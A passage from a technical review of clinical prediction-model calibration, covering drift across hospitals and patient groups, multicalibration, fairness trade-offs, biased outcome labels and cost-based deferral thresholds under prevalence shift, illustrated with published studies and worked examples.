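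In the Boston study, the AUROC also depended heavily on the method of analysis. It was 0.86 when the researchers used the highest score from each hospitalisation, or for sepsis cases the highest in the eight hours before onset. It was 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. That difference is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. When separate papers report different results for two hospitals, the difference may therefore come from the analysis. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing all four systems the same way.

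### Slopes and O:E at a new site

Other external validations measure calibration directly. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, predicted which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. They developed a random forest at a hospital in Nanjing and tested it on 122 patients at one in Zhenjiang. The AUROC was 0.896 on held-out patients in Nanjing and 0.892 in Zhenjiang. But the calibration slope in Zhenjiang was 0.304, so patients' log-odds differed less than a third as much as predicted. The model predicted about 29 cases there and 18 were observed, an O:E of 0.613.

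The outcome was almost equally common in the two cities, at 15.2% and 14.8%, so comparing event rates would not have revealed a problem. But a mutation in the promoter of the TERT gene, one of the model's strongest predictors, occurred in 7.5% of the training patients and 23.8% of those in Zhenjiang. The model had learned the mutation's effect from just 16 patients. If it had overestimated that effect, the error would have affected a much larger share of patients in Zhenjiang.

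The exact figures deserve little weight. With 18 events, the O:E has a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.94 from chance alone, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that external validation needs at least 100 to 200 events. The outcome counted at any time during follow-up, and median follow-up was 16 months in Zhenjiang but more than 30 in Nanjing, so some cancers in Zhenjiang may not have become resistant yet. About two thirds of the training patients had a predicted risk of 0.3% or less, and for many it was close to zero. Small differences in risk near zero are large differences in log-odds, so a few events among such patients could also pull the slope down sharply.

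A study of 35,702 operations in Japan has far more events (3,884). Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, used data from three hospitals of Nippon Medical School. They tested models on each hospital in turn after training them on the other two. The outcome was death or a major complication, such as an infection or a second operation, within 30 days. Its rate was similar across the three hospitals (9.7% to 11.8%), but the patients' median age ranged from 58 to 68 and the hospitals performed different mixes of operations.

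The models that included data from surgery and the first hours after it had a pooled AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82, with calibration slopes of 0.88 to 0.90 and intercepts of −0.37 to −0.22. At the lowest intercept, patients with a predicted risk of 50% had a true risk of about 41%. Those with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk of between 7% and 9%, depending on whether the researchers fitted the intercept and slope together. These errors are small compared with those of the COVID-19 models.

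Calibration varied by hospital and by algorithm, which the pooled figures do not show. Intercepts were mostly negative at two of the hospitals. At the third, Musashi Kosugi Hospital, two tree-based models had close to ideal calibration, while logistic regression had a slope of 1.24 and an intercept of 0.58, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 64%. The algorithms were trained on the same patients, so miscalibration at a new site depends on the model as well as the hospital.

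The researchers also trained models on all three hospitals' patients from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on patients from January 2024 to March 2025. Slopes were 1.00 to 1.05 and intercepts were within 0.05 of zero. In these data, calibration worsened more when models were used at another hospital than when they were used about a year later. The test over time was easier because the models had already learned from each hospital, and a longer gap might have worsened calibration more. The test between hospitals was also fairly easy, since all three belong to one academic network and use the same payment system.

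### Case mix, measurement and outcome definitions

The differences between sites have several possible causes, and case mix was clearly important in the COVID-19 data. Patients at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and in the Mexican national data had similar mean ages, 57 and 59, but 12% died in Sweden and 46% in Mexico. Differences in hypertension and heart disease can hardly explain a fourfold difference in mortality. The Mexican patients may have been much sicker on admission or may have received less intensive treatment. The Wang model includes no measure of severity on admission, so it could not adjust for the first possibility, and none of the models included information about later treatment.

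More detailed predictors do not necessarily solve the problem. The 4C Mortality Score, developed in Britain, includes oxygen saturation, breathing rate and blood tests, but its prediction interval for the O:E was still 0.21 to 2.39. The interval is wide partly because only six clusters had the necessary data.

Case mix also affected the first version of the Epic sepsis model. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. A version of the article from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute, IHPI, adds that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. These results are about general performance, not calibration alone.

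Measurement differs even between hospitals that treat similar patients. Epic advises users to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Whether a patient has a usable score therefore depends on how quickly the laboratory returns blood counts.

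Some predictors also require judgement, as recording hormonal therapy did. The Wells score for a blood clot in the lung includes the clinician's opinion on whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. Van Calster and colleagues report a kappa of 0.50 for agreement between clinicians on this item, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Outcome definitions probably explain little of the spread in the COVID-19 study, because death is easy to define, though most of the models predicted death in hospital, which can depend on how early a hospital discharges dying patients. Sepsis is much harder to define. All four US systems used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ dysfunction and suspected infection. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a hospital that orders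 more cultures can record a higher incidence of sepsis, even under the same written definition. Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter measure of organ dysfunction, so their sepsis cases may not match those at the other systems.

Experts can also disagree about labels. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52, so choosing different radiologists could alone change a model's apparent calibration. To separate the three causes of the spread, researchers would need to use the same measurements and labels at every site and then adjust for differences between patients. None of the multi-site studies here did all of this, so their results cannot show how much each cause contributed.

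### Training on many sites

A model trained at a single hospital learns that hospital's baseline risk. Training on many hospitals should help, but a simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose that risk factors have the same effects everywhere and only the baseline differs:

logit(risk at hospital j) = aⱼ + b × (patient's features)

Suppose also that the baselines aⱼ vary between hospitals with standard deviation τ, and that each hospital has enough patients to estimate its own baseline precisely. A model trained at one hospital and moved to another has a typical error of √2 × τ, or 1.41τ, because both hospitals may differ from the average. With k training hospitals, the typical error is √(1 + 1/k) × τ, which is 1.12τ for four hospitals and approaches τ as k grows. It stays above τ because training on more hospitals brings the model closer to the average hospital but does not change how far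 the new hospital is from that average.

The 4C score is consistent with this. Its developers used data from 260 British hospitals, and it was the only one of the eight COVID-19 models whose confidence interval for the slope included 1. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* tested it on 76,588 patients at 306 British hospitals during the second wave. The pooled slope was 1.09, and the intercept was 0.12, which means the odds of death were about 13% higher than predicted. In the international study, observed deaths were on average 29% below the prediction, and the O:E varied widely. The score may suit Britain because it was trained on hospitals across Britain, although pooled British figures can hide differences between individual hospitals. The large number of patients in the training data could also have prevented overfitting, regardless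 of the number of hospitals.

The same score was miscalibrated in a different way in seven emergency departments in Colombia. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* found that the score overestimated the risk of death at intermediate and high values and underestimated it at low ones. The paper suggests that corticosteroids and vaccination had changed the risk since the score was developed, so the change of country may not be the only cause.

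Developers can reduce τ if they know why hospitals differ. Van Calster and colleagues recommend standardising how hospitals measure predictors and considering the type of centre as a predictor. They also recommend leaving out one site at a time during development, as Nishino and colleagues did, so that developers can measure the spread before anyone uses the model. Leaving sites out is informative only if the sites differ. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies included external validation and that many relied on the same two public databases, MIMIC and eICU. Repeated success on those databases is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated in other intensive care units.

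A hospital can tune a model locally instead of using one meant for every hospital. Across the four US systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version of the Epic model and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the tuned second version. The narrower range may not be due to tuning, because Epic had also changed the algorithm and addressed earlier problems with the predictors and outcome labels. Every site tuned the new version, so Wong and colleagues could not compare it with an untuned one.

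PERISCOPE, a model that predicts infections after surgery, is a more direct test of local adjustment. *AI-based Postoperative Infection Prediction* describes its use at three hospitals with infection rates of 14%, 14% and 4%. If the third hospital differed only in its infection rate, the true odds of infection there would be about a quarter of those predicted by a model calibrated at either of the others, and a predicted risk of 20% would mean a true risk of about 6%. The researchers refitted the model's weights on local data, and the local versions had the highest AUROC at each hospital, between 0.82 and 0.91. Correcting for infection rates alone would not have changed the AUROC, so the improvement suggests that the hospitals also differed in other ways.

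## Is a model that is calibrated on average calibrated for each patient group?

A hospital that adjusts a model to its own data corrects the predictions for its patients as a whole. The predictions can still be too low for one group and too high for another, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. In this hypothetical example, a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 40%, and the hospital has 500 patients in each of two groups.

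| Predicted risk | Group A: patients | With outcome | Group B: patients | With outcome | Both groups with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 60 (15%) | 400 | 20 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 40% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 110 (22%) | 500 | 50 (10%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The model predicts 160 events and 160 occur, so the O:E is 1. The ECE is 0 and the calibration curve lies on the diagonal. But the model predicts 80 events in each group, and the O:E is 1.38 in group A and 0.63 in group B. If doctors start treatment at a risk of 12%, they won't treat 400 patients in group A whose true risk is 15%.

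The overall ratio is a weighted average of the group ratios:

O:E = sum over groups of (group's share of predicted events) × (group's O:E)

The weights depend on the hospital's patient mix. If group A grows from 50% to 80% of the patients and nothing changes within either group, the new mix causes calibration drift, raising the overall O:E from 1 to about 1.23 (0.8 × 1.375 + 0.2 × 0.625). If the hospital responds by multiplying every prediction by 1.23, the overall O:E returns to about 1, but the O:E in group B falls from 0.63 to 0.51.

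### Cardiovascular risk by age and ethnicity

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which prediction errors cancelled out across age groups. Researchers had tested two equations for ten-year cardiovascular risk on 1.1 million women in British general practice. The Framingham score predicted 3% more events than occurred, and QRISK2 predicted 1% more. When the researchers split the women into five-year age bands, the Framingham score overestimated risk between 40 and 64 and underestimated it between 70 and 74. The score could therefore underestimate risk in a practice with many older patients and overestimate it in a practice with younger patients. QRISK2 was accurate in every age band, so a model can be calibrated both overall and by age. Riley and colleagues leave open whether that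 accuracy holds in each practice.

Doctors in the United States long used the pooled cohort equations, which include race as a predictor. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a successor, PREVENT, which omits race. Its base version uses standard risk factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function. The full version adds two laboratory tests and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 542,848 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California, followed for up to ten years from 2009. The paper reports predicted events divided by observed events, so the table inverts its figures to give the O:E. The C index is a form of the AUROC for events over time.

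| Group | Adults | C index, base | O:E, base | O:E, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.764 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.757 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 0.773 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.806 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.760 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 0.757 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.748 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
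| South Asian | 9,793 | 0.761 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 0.738 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 0.755 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

If the base version's error is proportional at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 12% for White adults and 7% for Korean adults. The groups differ much less in how well the model ranks patients by risk. Au and colleagues call the miscalibration modest, which is fair for most groups, but a gap as large as the one between White and Korean adults can determine whether a patient crosses a treatment threshold.

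The full version gives every group lower predictions, which corrects most of the overestimation among Asian adults but worsens the underestimation among White adults. Its errors also cancel out within the Asian category, where the overall O:E is 1.04 even though predictions for South Asian adults are nearly a fifth too low. The true spread within that category is uncertain because 24.3% of Asian adults had not specified an ethnicity. Au and colleagues suggest that the two laboratory tests were missing more often for Asian than for White adults, but in their data the tests were missing more often for White adults. They also counted people with no recorded smoking status, about 30% of the cohort, as non-smokers. This lowers predictions for any smokers among them and may explain some of the underestimation.

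Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 primary-care patients of Sutter Health in Northern California. They fitted a line to observed against predicted risk across ten risk groups, where a slope above 1 means the model underestimates risk. The slope was 1.18 for White patients, 1.16 for Black patients, 1.02 for Hispanic patients and 0.84 for Asian patients. It was 0.99 for Asian Indian patients but 0.73 for Chinese patients. The older pooled cohort equations overestimated risk in every group, so the errors didn't cancel and the overestimate also appears in the overall figures.

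Both Californian studies found that PREVENT underestimated risk for White patients and overestimated it for Asian patients as a whole. Their results differ more for smaller groups. Filipino patients had an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.94 at Kaiser but a slope of 0.77 at Sutter. However, these are different measures, and the Sutter study counted outpatient diagnoses, while the Kaiser study mostly required a hospital stay.

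A group's share of the training data is a poor guide to how well a model is calibrated for that group, though such errors are often attributed to under-representation. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, a commentary on the 2025 US blood pressure guideline, the data behind PREVENT were 3% Asian and 5% Hispanic. Yet PREVENT was well calibrated for Hispanic patients at Sutter, and in both systems it underestimated risk for White patients, who made up nearly 80% of the original cohort.

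Models developed locally may work better. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026), a Framingham score adapted to Singapore was satisfactorily calibrated for most combinations of sex and ethnicity in two cohorts. The exceptions were Chinese and Indian men in one cohort, whose risk it overestimated. A version of the pooled cohort equations overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay people, and recalibration removed much of that error.

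### Sex, deprivation and race in machine-learning models

*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) compared calibration by sex, rural residence and residential instability, a measure of neighbourhood disadvantage. The models ranked patients about equally well in all groups, but the ECE often differed by more than 20% between the sexes and between more and less stable neighbourhoods. The researchers applied Platt scaling, which fits one logistic curve to all of a model's outputs. This improved overall calibration but widened the disparity between groups.

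This result may sound worse than it was, because the study measured disparity as a ratio. If the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.03 in one group and from 0.08 to 0.01 in another, predictions are better calibrated for both groups, yet the ratio of their errors rises from 1.25 to 3. A hospital needs each group's calibration error to know whether a correction harmed any group.

In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (2026), the integrated calibration index, which averages the distance between predicted and observed risk, was 0.437 overall and 0.518 for Black patients. Training that prioritized the worst-performing group reduced the index for Black patients to 0.299 and barely changed the overall index. Their average error was then smaller than the full cohort's, but average errors of 30 to 43 percentage points are far too large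 for any group.

Many audits don't measure calibration by group. Wong and colleagues audited the second Epic sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and reported each group's incidence, scores and AUROC but not its calibration. *Peeking into a black box, the fairness and generalizability* (2022) points out that even a group's observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) can mislead, because overestimates at some levels of risk can cancel out underestimates at others.

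### Multicalibration

A hospital could correct each group separately, but every patient belongs to several groups. Predictions can be right for women as a whole and for Asian patients as a whole, and still be wrong for Asian women. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that covers many overlapping groups together. For every group in a chosen list, and for every bin of predictions within that group, it requires

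|average prediction − observed frequency| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The algorithm works on the outputs of a finished model:

1. It sorts each group's predictions into bins and calculates the gap in every bin.
2. It picks a bin whose gap exceeds α, such as the one with the largest gap, and shifts the predictions of the patients in it by that gap.
3. It recalculates all the gaps, because a change for Asian women also changes the averages for women and for Asian patients.
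4. It repeats these steps until no gap exceeds α, ignoring bins that hold less than a minimum share γ of all patients.

In the example at the start of this section, the algorithm would begin with the patients with a prediction of 40%, where both groups have a gap of ten percentage points. It would raise group A's prediction to 50% and lower group B's to 30%, then change the two predictions of 10% to 15% and 5%.

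The algorithm stops after at most 1/(α²γ) corrections. Shifting a bin's predictions by its gap d reduces the model's mean squared error by d² times the bin's share of patients. This reduction is at least α²γ, and the mean squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0.

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, adapted the algorithm for two established models, the pooled cohort equations and FRAX, which predicts fractures. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of these groups. According to an early abstract on SlidesLive (2019), the correction reduced the variance in average calibration between groups by 98.8% for the pooled cohort equations and 95.7% for FRAX. After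 correction, the ratio between predicted and observed risk for the middle three fifths of groups ranged from 0.97 to 1.07 for the pooled cohort equations and from 0.95 to 1.03 for FRAX. The AUROC rose by less than half a percent.

A later test showed smaller gains. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. They compared correcting for race, ethnicity and gender separately with correcting for combinations of them. The table gives the average ECE across the combined groups.

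| Hospital | Visits | No correction | One attribute at a time | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 160,016 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's | 22,222 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

The AUROC hardly changed at either hospital. The remaining errors were well above the tolerance of 0.01 that Lett and colleagues set, probably in part because small groups give noisy estimates. Lett and colleagues trained on half of the visits and ignored bins with less than 0.1% of that half, so a bin at Beth Israel Deaconess could have as few as about 80 visits. With 80 patients and a true risk of 20%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, more than four times the tolerance. The algorithm can therefore adjust predictions to fit chance variation. To measure a 20% risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 6,000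 patients in that bin alone.

Barda and colleagues had data on that scale. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, they used more than a million patients for each model and required at least 5,000 in each group. Few hospitals have data on that many patients. The review also notes that they tested the correction only on other patients of the same Israeli health organisation, Clalit.

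Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested whether such a correction still works in a new population. They used multiaccuracy, a weaker standard that requires the average prediction to be right in each group but not within each range of predicted risk. One experiment simulated a change of place and period, and the other simulated a change caused by migration. In the new populations, the correction still reduced the average error across groups by 71.8% and the variance of that error by 70.7%.

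That result is expected when only the group mix changes, because if every group has an O:E of 1, the weighted average is 1 whatever the weights. But the correction can fail if the risk within a group changes, for example because one hospital treats those patients better. Kapash and colleagues also measured only average calibration, so high and low predictions within a group could still have been wrong in opposite directions.

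### Calibration and equal error rates

Some researchers instead consider a model fair if its false-negative and false-positive rates are the same in every group. The false-negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without it whom the model flags. Lett and colleagues, citing a 2016 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, note that a model generally can't have equal error rates and also be calibrated in every group when the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

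The core of the proof is short. In a group with prevalence π, let m₁ be the average prediction for patients with the outcome and m₀ the average for patients without it. In a calibrated model, the average prediction equals the prevalence:

π × m₁ + (1 − π) × m₀ = π

which rearranges to

m₀ / (1 − m₁) = π / (1 − π)

If two groups had the same m₁ and the same m₀, the left side would be the same for both, so their prevalence would be the same too. The only exception is a perfect model, where m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. Error rates at a single cut-off can still match by coincidence.

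In practice, prevalence often differs widely between patient groups. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the hospital admitted 56.2% of patients aged 65 or older and 31.5% of younger patients, while the AUROC was about 0.81 for both groups. Suppose a calibrated model gave admitted patients an average prediction of 65% in each age group. Patients who went home would then have an average prediction of 45% if they were older and 16% if they were younger. At a shared cut-off of 35%, close to the one in the study, the model would probably raise many more false alarms for older patients.

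The argument for calibration is that doctors treat according to risk. If a drug is worth taking at a 10% risk, it is worth taking for every patient with that risk, provided the benefit and side effects are similar. To equalise error rates, a developer has to set different cut-offs for different groups, distort the probabilities or make the model less accurate for some patients. In each case, some patients receive treatment that doesn't match their risk.

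A calibrated model can still miss sick patients more often in one group than in others, which is the argument for focusing on error rates. Lett and colleagues argue that a hospital might prioritize either calibration or error rates, depending on its patients and where its existing inequities lie. They also trained separate models to reduce the highest false-negative rate in any group. They did not try to make the rates equal, because a developer can do that by making the model worse for the groups it serves best. The average false-negative rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at Beth Israel Deaconess and from 10.8% to 10.2% at Boston Children's.

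Calibration matters more than equal false-negative rates where a guideline ties treatment to a level of risk, as with drugs to prevent heart disease. A high false-negative rate in one group still deserves investigation. It may only mean that more of the group's cases occur among low-risk patients, but it can also mean that the model lacks information that would identify those cases. In that case, better data could help the group without harming anyone else.

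### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All of these methods assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that a model can predict biased data accurately and still make errors that the data don't show. Suppose that 20% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 18% in one group and 12% in the other because patients in the second group get fewer tests. A model calibrated to the diagnoses predicts an average risk of 12% for the second group. The O:E for that group is 1 when calculated from the diagnoses but 1.67 when calculated from the actual cases of disease.

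This problem is hard to rule out in the emergency admissions data. Beth Israel Deaconess admitted 39% of White patients and 14% of Black patients. Age may explain part of the difference, since admitted patients were on average 12 years older than those who went home. But admission is a doctor's decision, and Lett and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients wait longer for a first evaluation and for a bed. If doctors also sent home some Black patients who needed a bed, multicalibration would calibrate the model to those decisions.

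Missing follow-up can have a similar effect. The lowest slope in the Sutter study, 0.71, was for patients of unknown ethnicity, who also had the shortest average follow-up (6.6 years, compared with 8.4 for White patients). PREVENT may have overestimated their risk, or the records may have missed some of their heart attacks and strokes.

A second measure of health can help settle such questions, but more data of the same kind won't. *Peeking into a black box* compares how many other illnesses patients have at the same predicted risk. If patients in one group are consistently sicker than others with the same score, their recorded outcomes may understate their need. But this comparison also depends on diagnoses, so a group that doctors test less often may look healthier than it is.

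## What happens to a fixed deferral threshold when calibration drifts?

A hospital can use a model's predicted risks to decide which patients a clinician needs to see. The model might clear patients at low risk of a disease without review and defer the rest to a clinician. The deferral threshold is the score or confidence at which this switch happens. If the hospital keeps the threshold fixed while calibration drifts, the same threshold will correspond to a different level of actual risk.

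### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, M the cost of missing a case and R the cost of a review, which is mostly the clinician's time. Assume for now that clinicians find every case they review. Clearing a patient has an expected cost of p × M, and deferring the patient costs R. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

p × M > R, or p > R/M

If a missed case is 50 times as costly as a review, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

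This is a one-sided version of Chow's 1970 rule. Under the general rule, a model should defer a case when its probability of error exceeds c, the cost of deferral divided by the cost of an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds that deferral has to cost more than a correct prediction and less than a wrong one. If both kinds of error cost the same, a yes-or-no question has two cut-offs, c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the model answers "no" below 20% and "yes" above 80%, and a clinician decides the cases in between. The clearance example needs only the lower cut-off because a clinician sees everyone who may be ill.

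The derivation relies on calibration in one step, where it replaces the true risk p, which is unknown, with the hospital's score s. The expected loss from clearing a patient with score s is P(disease | score = s) × M. Comparing s with R/M is therefore correct if P(disease | score = s) = s, which is the definition of calibration.

The rule doesn't require every probability to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the upper cut-off is 80%, it makes no difference whether a patient's risk is 88% or 96%. A model could be badly miscalibrated at high risks and still defer the right patients, as long as it puts them on the correct side of 2%.

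### A 2% cut-off when prevalence changes

Suppose the model is calibrated where 10% of patients have the disease, and prevalence then rises to 20% with no other change. Every patient's true odds are now 2.25 times the predicted odds, by the odds correction for prevalence shift, so a patient at the 2% cut-off has a true risk of 4.4%. To restore a true risk of 2% at the cut-off, the hospital has to divide the cut-off's odds by 2.25, which lowers it to a predicted risk of about 0.9%.

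If prevalence instead falls to 5%, the true odds are 0.47 times the predicted odds. A patient at the cut-off then has a true risk of about 1%, and the hospital could raise the cut-off to about 4.1%. This table shows the consequences for 10,000 hypothetical patients.

| Predicted risk | Decision | Prevalence 10%: patients | With disease | Prevalence 20%: patients | With disease | Prevalence 5%: patients | With disease |
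|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Clear | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 3,578 | 40 (1.1%) | 4,211 | 10 (0.2%) |
| 1.5% | Clear | 2,000 | 30 (1.5%) | 1,811 | 60 (3.3%) | 2,094 | 15 (0.7%) |
| 3% | Defer | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 1,844 | 120 (6.5%) | 2,078 | 30 (1.4%) |
| Above 10% | Defer | 2,000 | 890 (44.5%) | 2,767 | 1,780 (64%) | 1,617 | 445 (28%) |

When prevalence doubles, the model clears patients whom a clinician should see. Of the 5,389 patients it clears, 100 have the disease, compared with 50 before. Patients with a score of 1.5% now have a true risk of 3.3%, which is high enough to need review. Lowering the threshold to 0.9% would add 1,811 reviews and find 60 more cases. Finding a case is worth 50 reviews, so keeping the old threshold causes a net loss equivalent to 1,189 reviews (60 × 50 − 1,811).

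When prevalence halves, clinicians review too many patients. More than half of their reviews are of the 2,078 patients with a score of 3%, whose true risk is now only 1.4%. These reviews find 30 cases, which are worth 1,500 reviews, so keeping the old threshold wastes the equivalent of 578 reviews.

The total workload is a poor guide to either problem. When prevalence doubles, it rises from 4,000 reviews to about 4,600, even though clinicians are seeing too few patients. A manager who raises the cut-off to reduce the workload will cause more missed cases. When prevalence halves, the workload falls slightly, so staff may not notice that most of the reviews are unnecessary.

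Other kinds of drift can cause overload that staff would notice, like the rise in sepsis alerts at the German community hospital. One cut-off can also cause both failures at once if the model underestimates risk in one patient group, as the PREVENT equations did for White adults in California, and overestimates it in another, as they did for Korean adults there.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested fixed cut-offs on neural networks trained for 30 tasks with public medical images, including X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy. Of these tasks, 24 had two possible answers. They tuned the cut-offs on data with equal numbers in each class, then tested them on samples in which one class was up to ten times as common as the other. After the shift, these cut-offs were no longer the best ones. Recalibrating the networks to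 the new prevalence and choosing the most probable answer lowered the expected loss from errors by an average of 25%.

The method needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, and it still worked when that estimate was slightly wrong. But Godau and colleagues created the shifts by resampling, so the images within each class stayed the same, as the odds correction requires. They also weighted all errors equally, so the 25% doesn't apply to a clearance rule that treats a missed case as 50 times as bad as a review.

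### When a drifted threshold does little harm

A wrong threshold changes the decision only for patients who score between the old cut-off and the correct one. The total harm is the sum, over those patients, of

|true risk × M − R|

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* They show that each wrong deferral decision increases the expected loss by the difference between the two options' expected losses.

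If few patients score near the threshold, the harm is small. With 200 patients at a score of 1.5% instead of 2,000, the loss from doubled prevalence would be about 119 reviews instead of 1,189. With no patients at that score, the loss would be zero, even though the model would still be miscalibrated for everyone else.

Small drifts also do disproportionately little harm. For a patient whose true risk is close to 2%, clearance and review have nearly the same expected harm, so a wrong decision matters little. If patients are spread evenly around the threshold, doubling the drift doubles both the number of wrong decisions and the average harm from each, so the total harm is four times as large. A hospital therefore needs to know how many patients score near its threshold as well as how large the calibration error is.

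### Conservative thresholds

A hospital may expect some miscalibration without knowing its direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive a threshold for this situation. They define regret as the net benefit a hospital loses by using one threshold instead of the best one in hindsight, and they choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the calibration error could be as large as α at any score, and t is the ordinary threshold. The conservative threshold is then

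- 0 if t is at most α/2
- 2t − α if t is between α/2 and α
- t if t is between α and 1 − α

with a mirror image of the first two lines near 100%.

A low threshold falls because missing a patient with the disease does more harm than reviewing a healthy one. At t = 2%, the benefit of reviewing a patient with the disease is 49 times the harm of reviewing a healthy patient. If the possible error is 3 percentage points, the 2% threshold falls to 1%. If it is 4 points or more, the threshold falls to 0 and clinicians review every patient.

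This rule can be too cautious for clearance decisions because α has to cover the largest error at any score. When prevalence doubles in the example above, the error is only 2.4 points at a score of 2%, but 20 points at a score of 40%. A hospital that set α at 20 points would clear no patients. If it knew that only prevalence had changed, it could use a cut-off of 0.9% and still clear 3,578 patients. Lowering the threshold would also worsen overload if the drift were in the other direction.

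Rothblum and Yona tested their approach on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a model that left out hypoxia, a lack of oxygen before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia than for those without. At some thresholds, using the model for the hypoxia group gave a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one.

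A conservative threshold with α at 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm. Rothblum and Yona based the formula on the ECE because the version based on the largest error was often too cautious. At that α, the ECE version leads to treating almost everyone when the ordinary threshold is below about 17%, and no one when it is above about 83%. In those ranges, it removes the harm mostly by ignoring the model's predictions. In another of their experiments, a large α greatly reduced net benefit once the model had enough training data to be well calibrated.

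### Confidence cut-offs and rare conditions

Some deferral rules use the model's confidence in its answer instead of the predicted risk. Such a rule treats predicted risks of 10% and 90% alike, because the more probable answer has a predicted probability of 90% in both cases. If the hospital defers only cases below 90% confidence, the model clears a patient with an 8% risk of a dangerous disease. That is four times the risk at which a review becomes worthwhile in the example above.

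In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied confidence-based deferral for 25 conditions in intensive care patients, using models that combined health records with chest X-rays. They removed the least certain predictions step by step and measured how well each model ranked the remaining patients, using AUROC. MedFuse's average AUROC was 0.739 for all patients but 0.705 when averaged over the levels of deferral, although the researchers had expected AUROC to rise as uncertain cases were removed.

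Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to class-dependent miscalibration, calibration errors that differ between patients with and without a condition. MedFuse's average ECE was only 0.02, but the corresponding error among patients who had the condition was 0.49. In MedFuse and two other models, conditions with a larger error among these patients tended to have worse results after deferral. If this explanation is right, deferral is least reliable for rarer conditions, where a missed diagnosis can be especially harmful.

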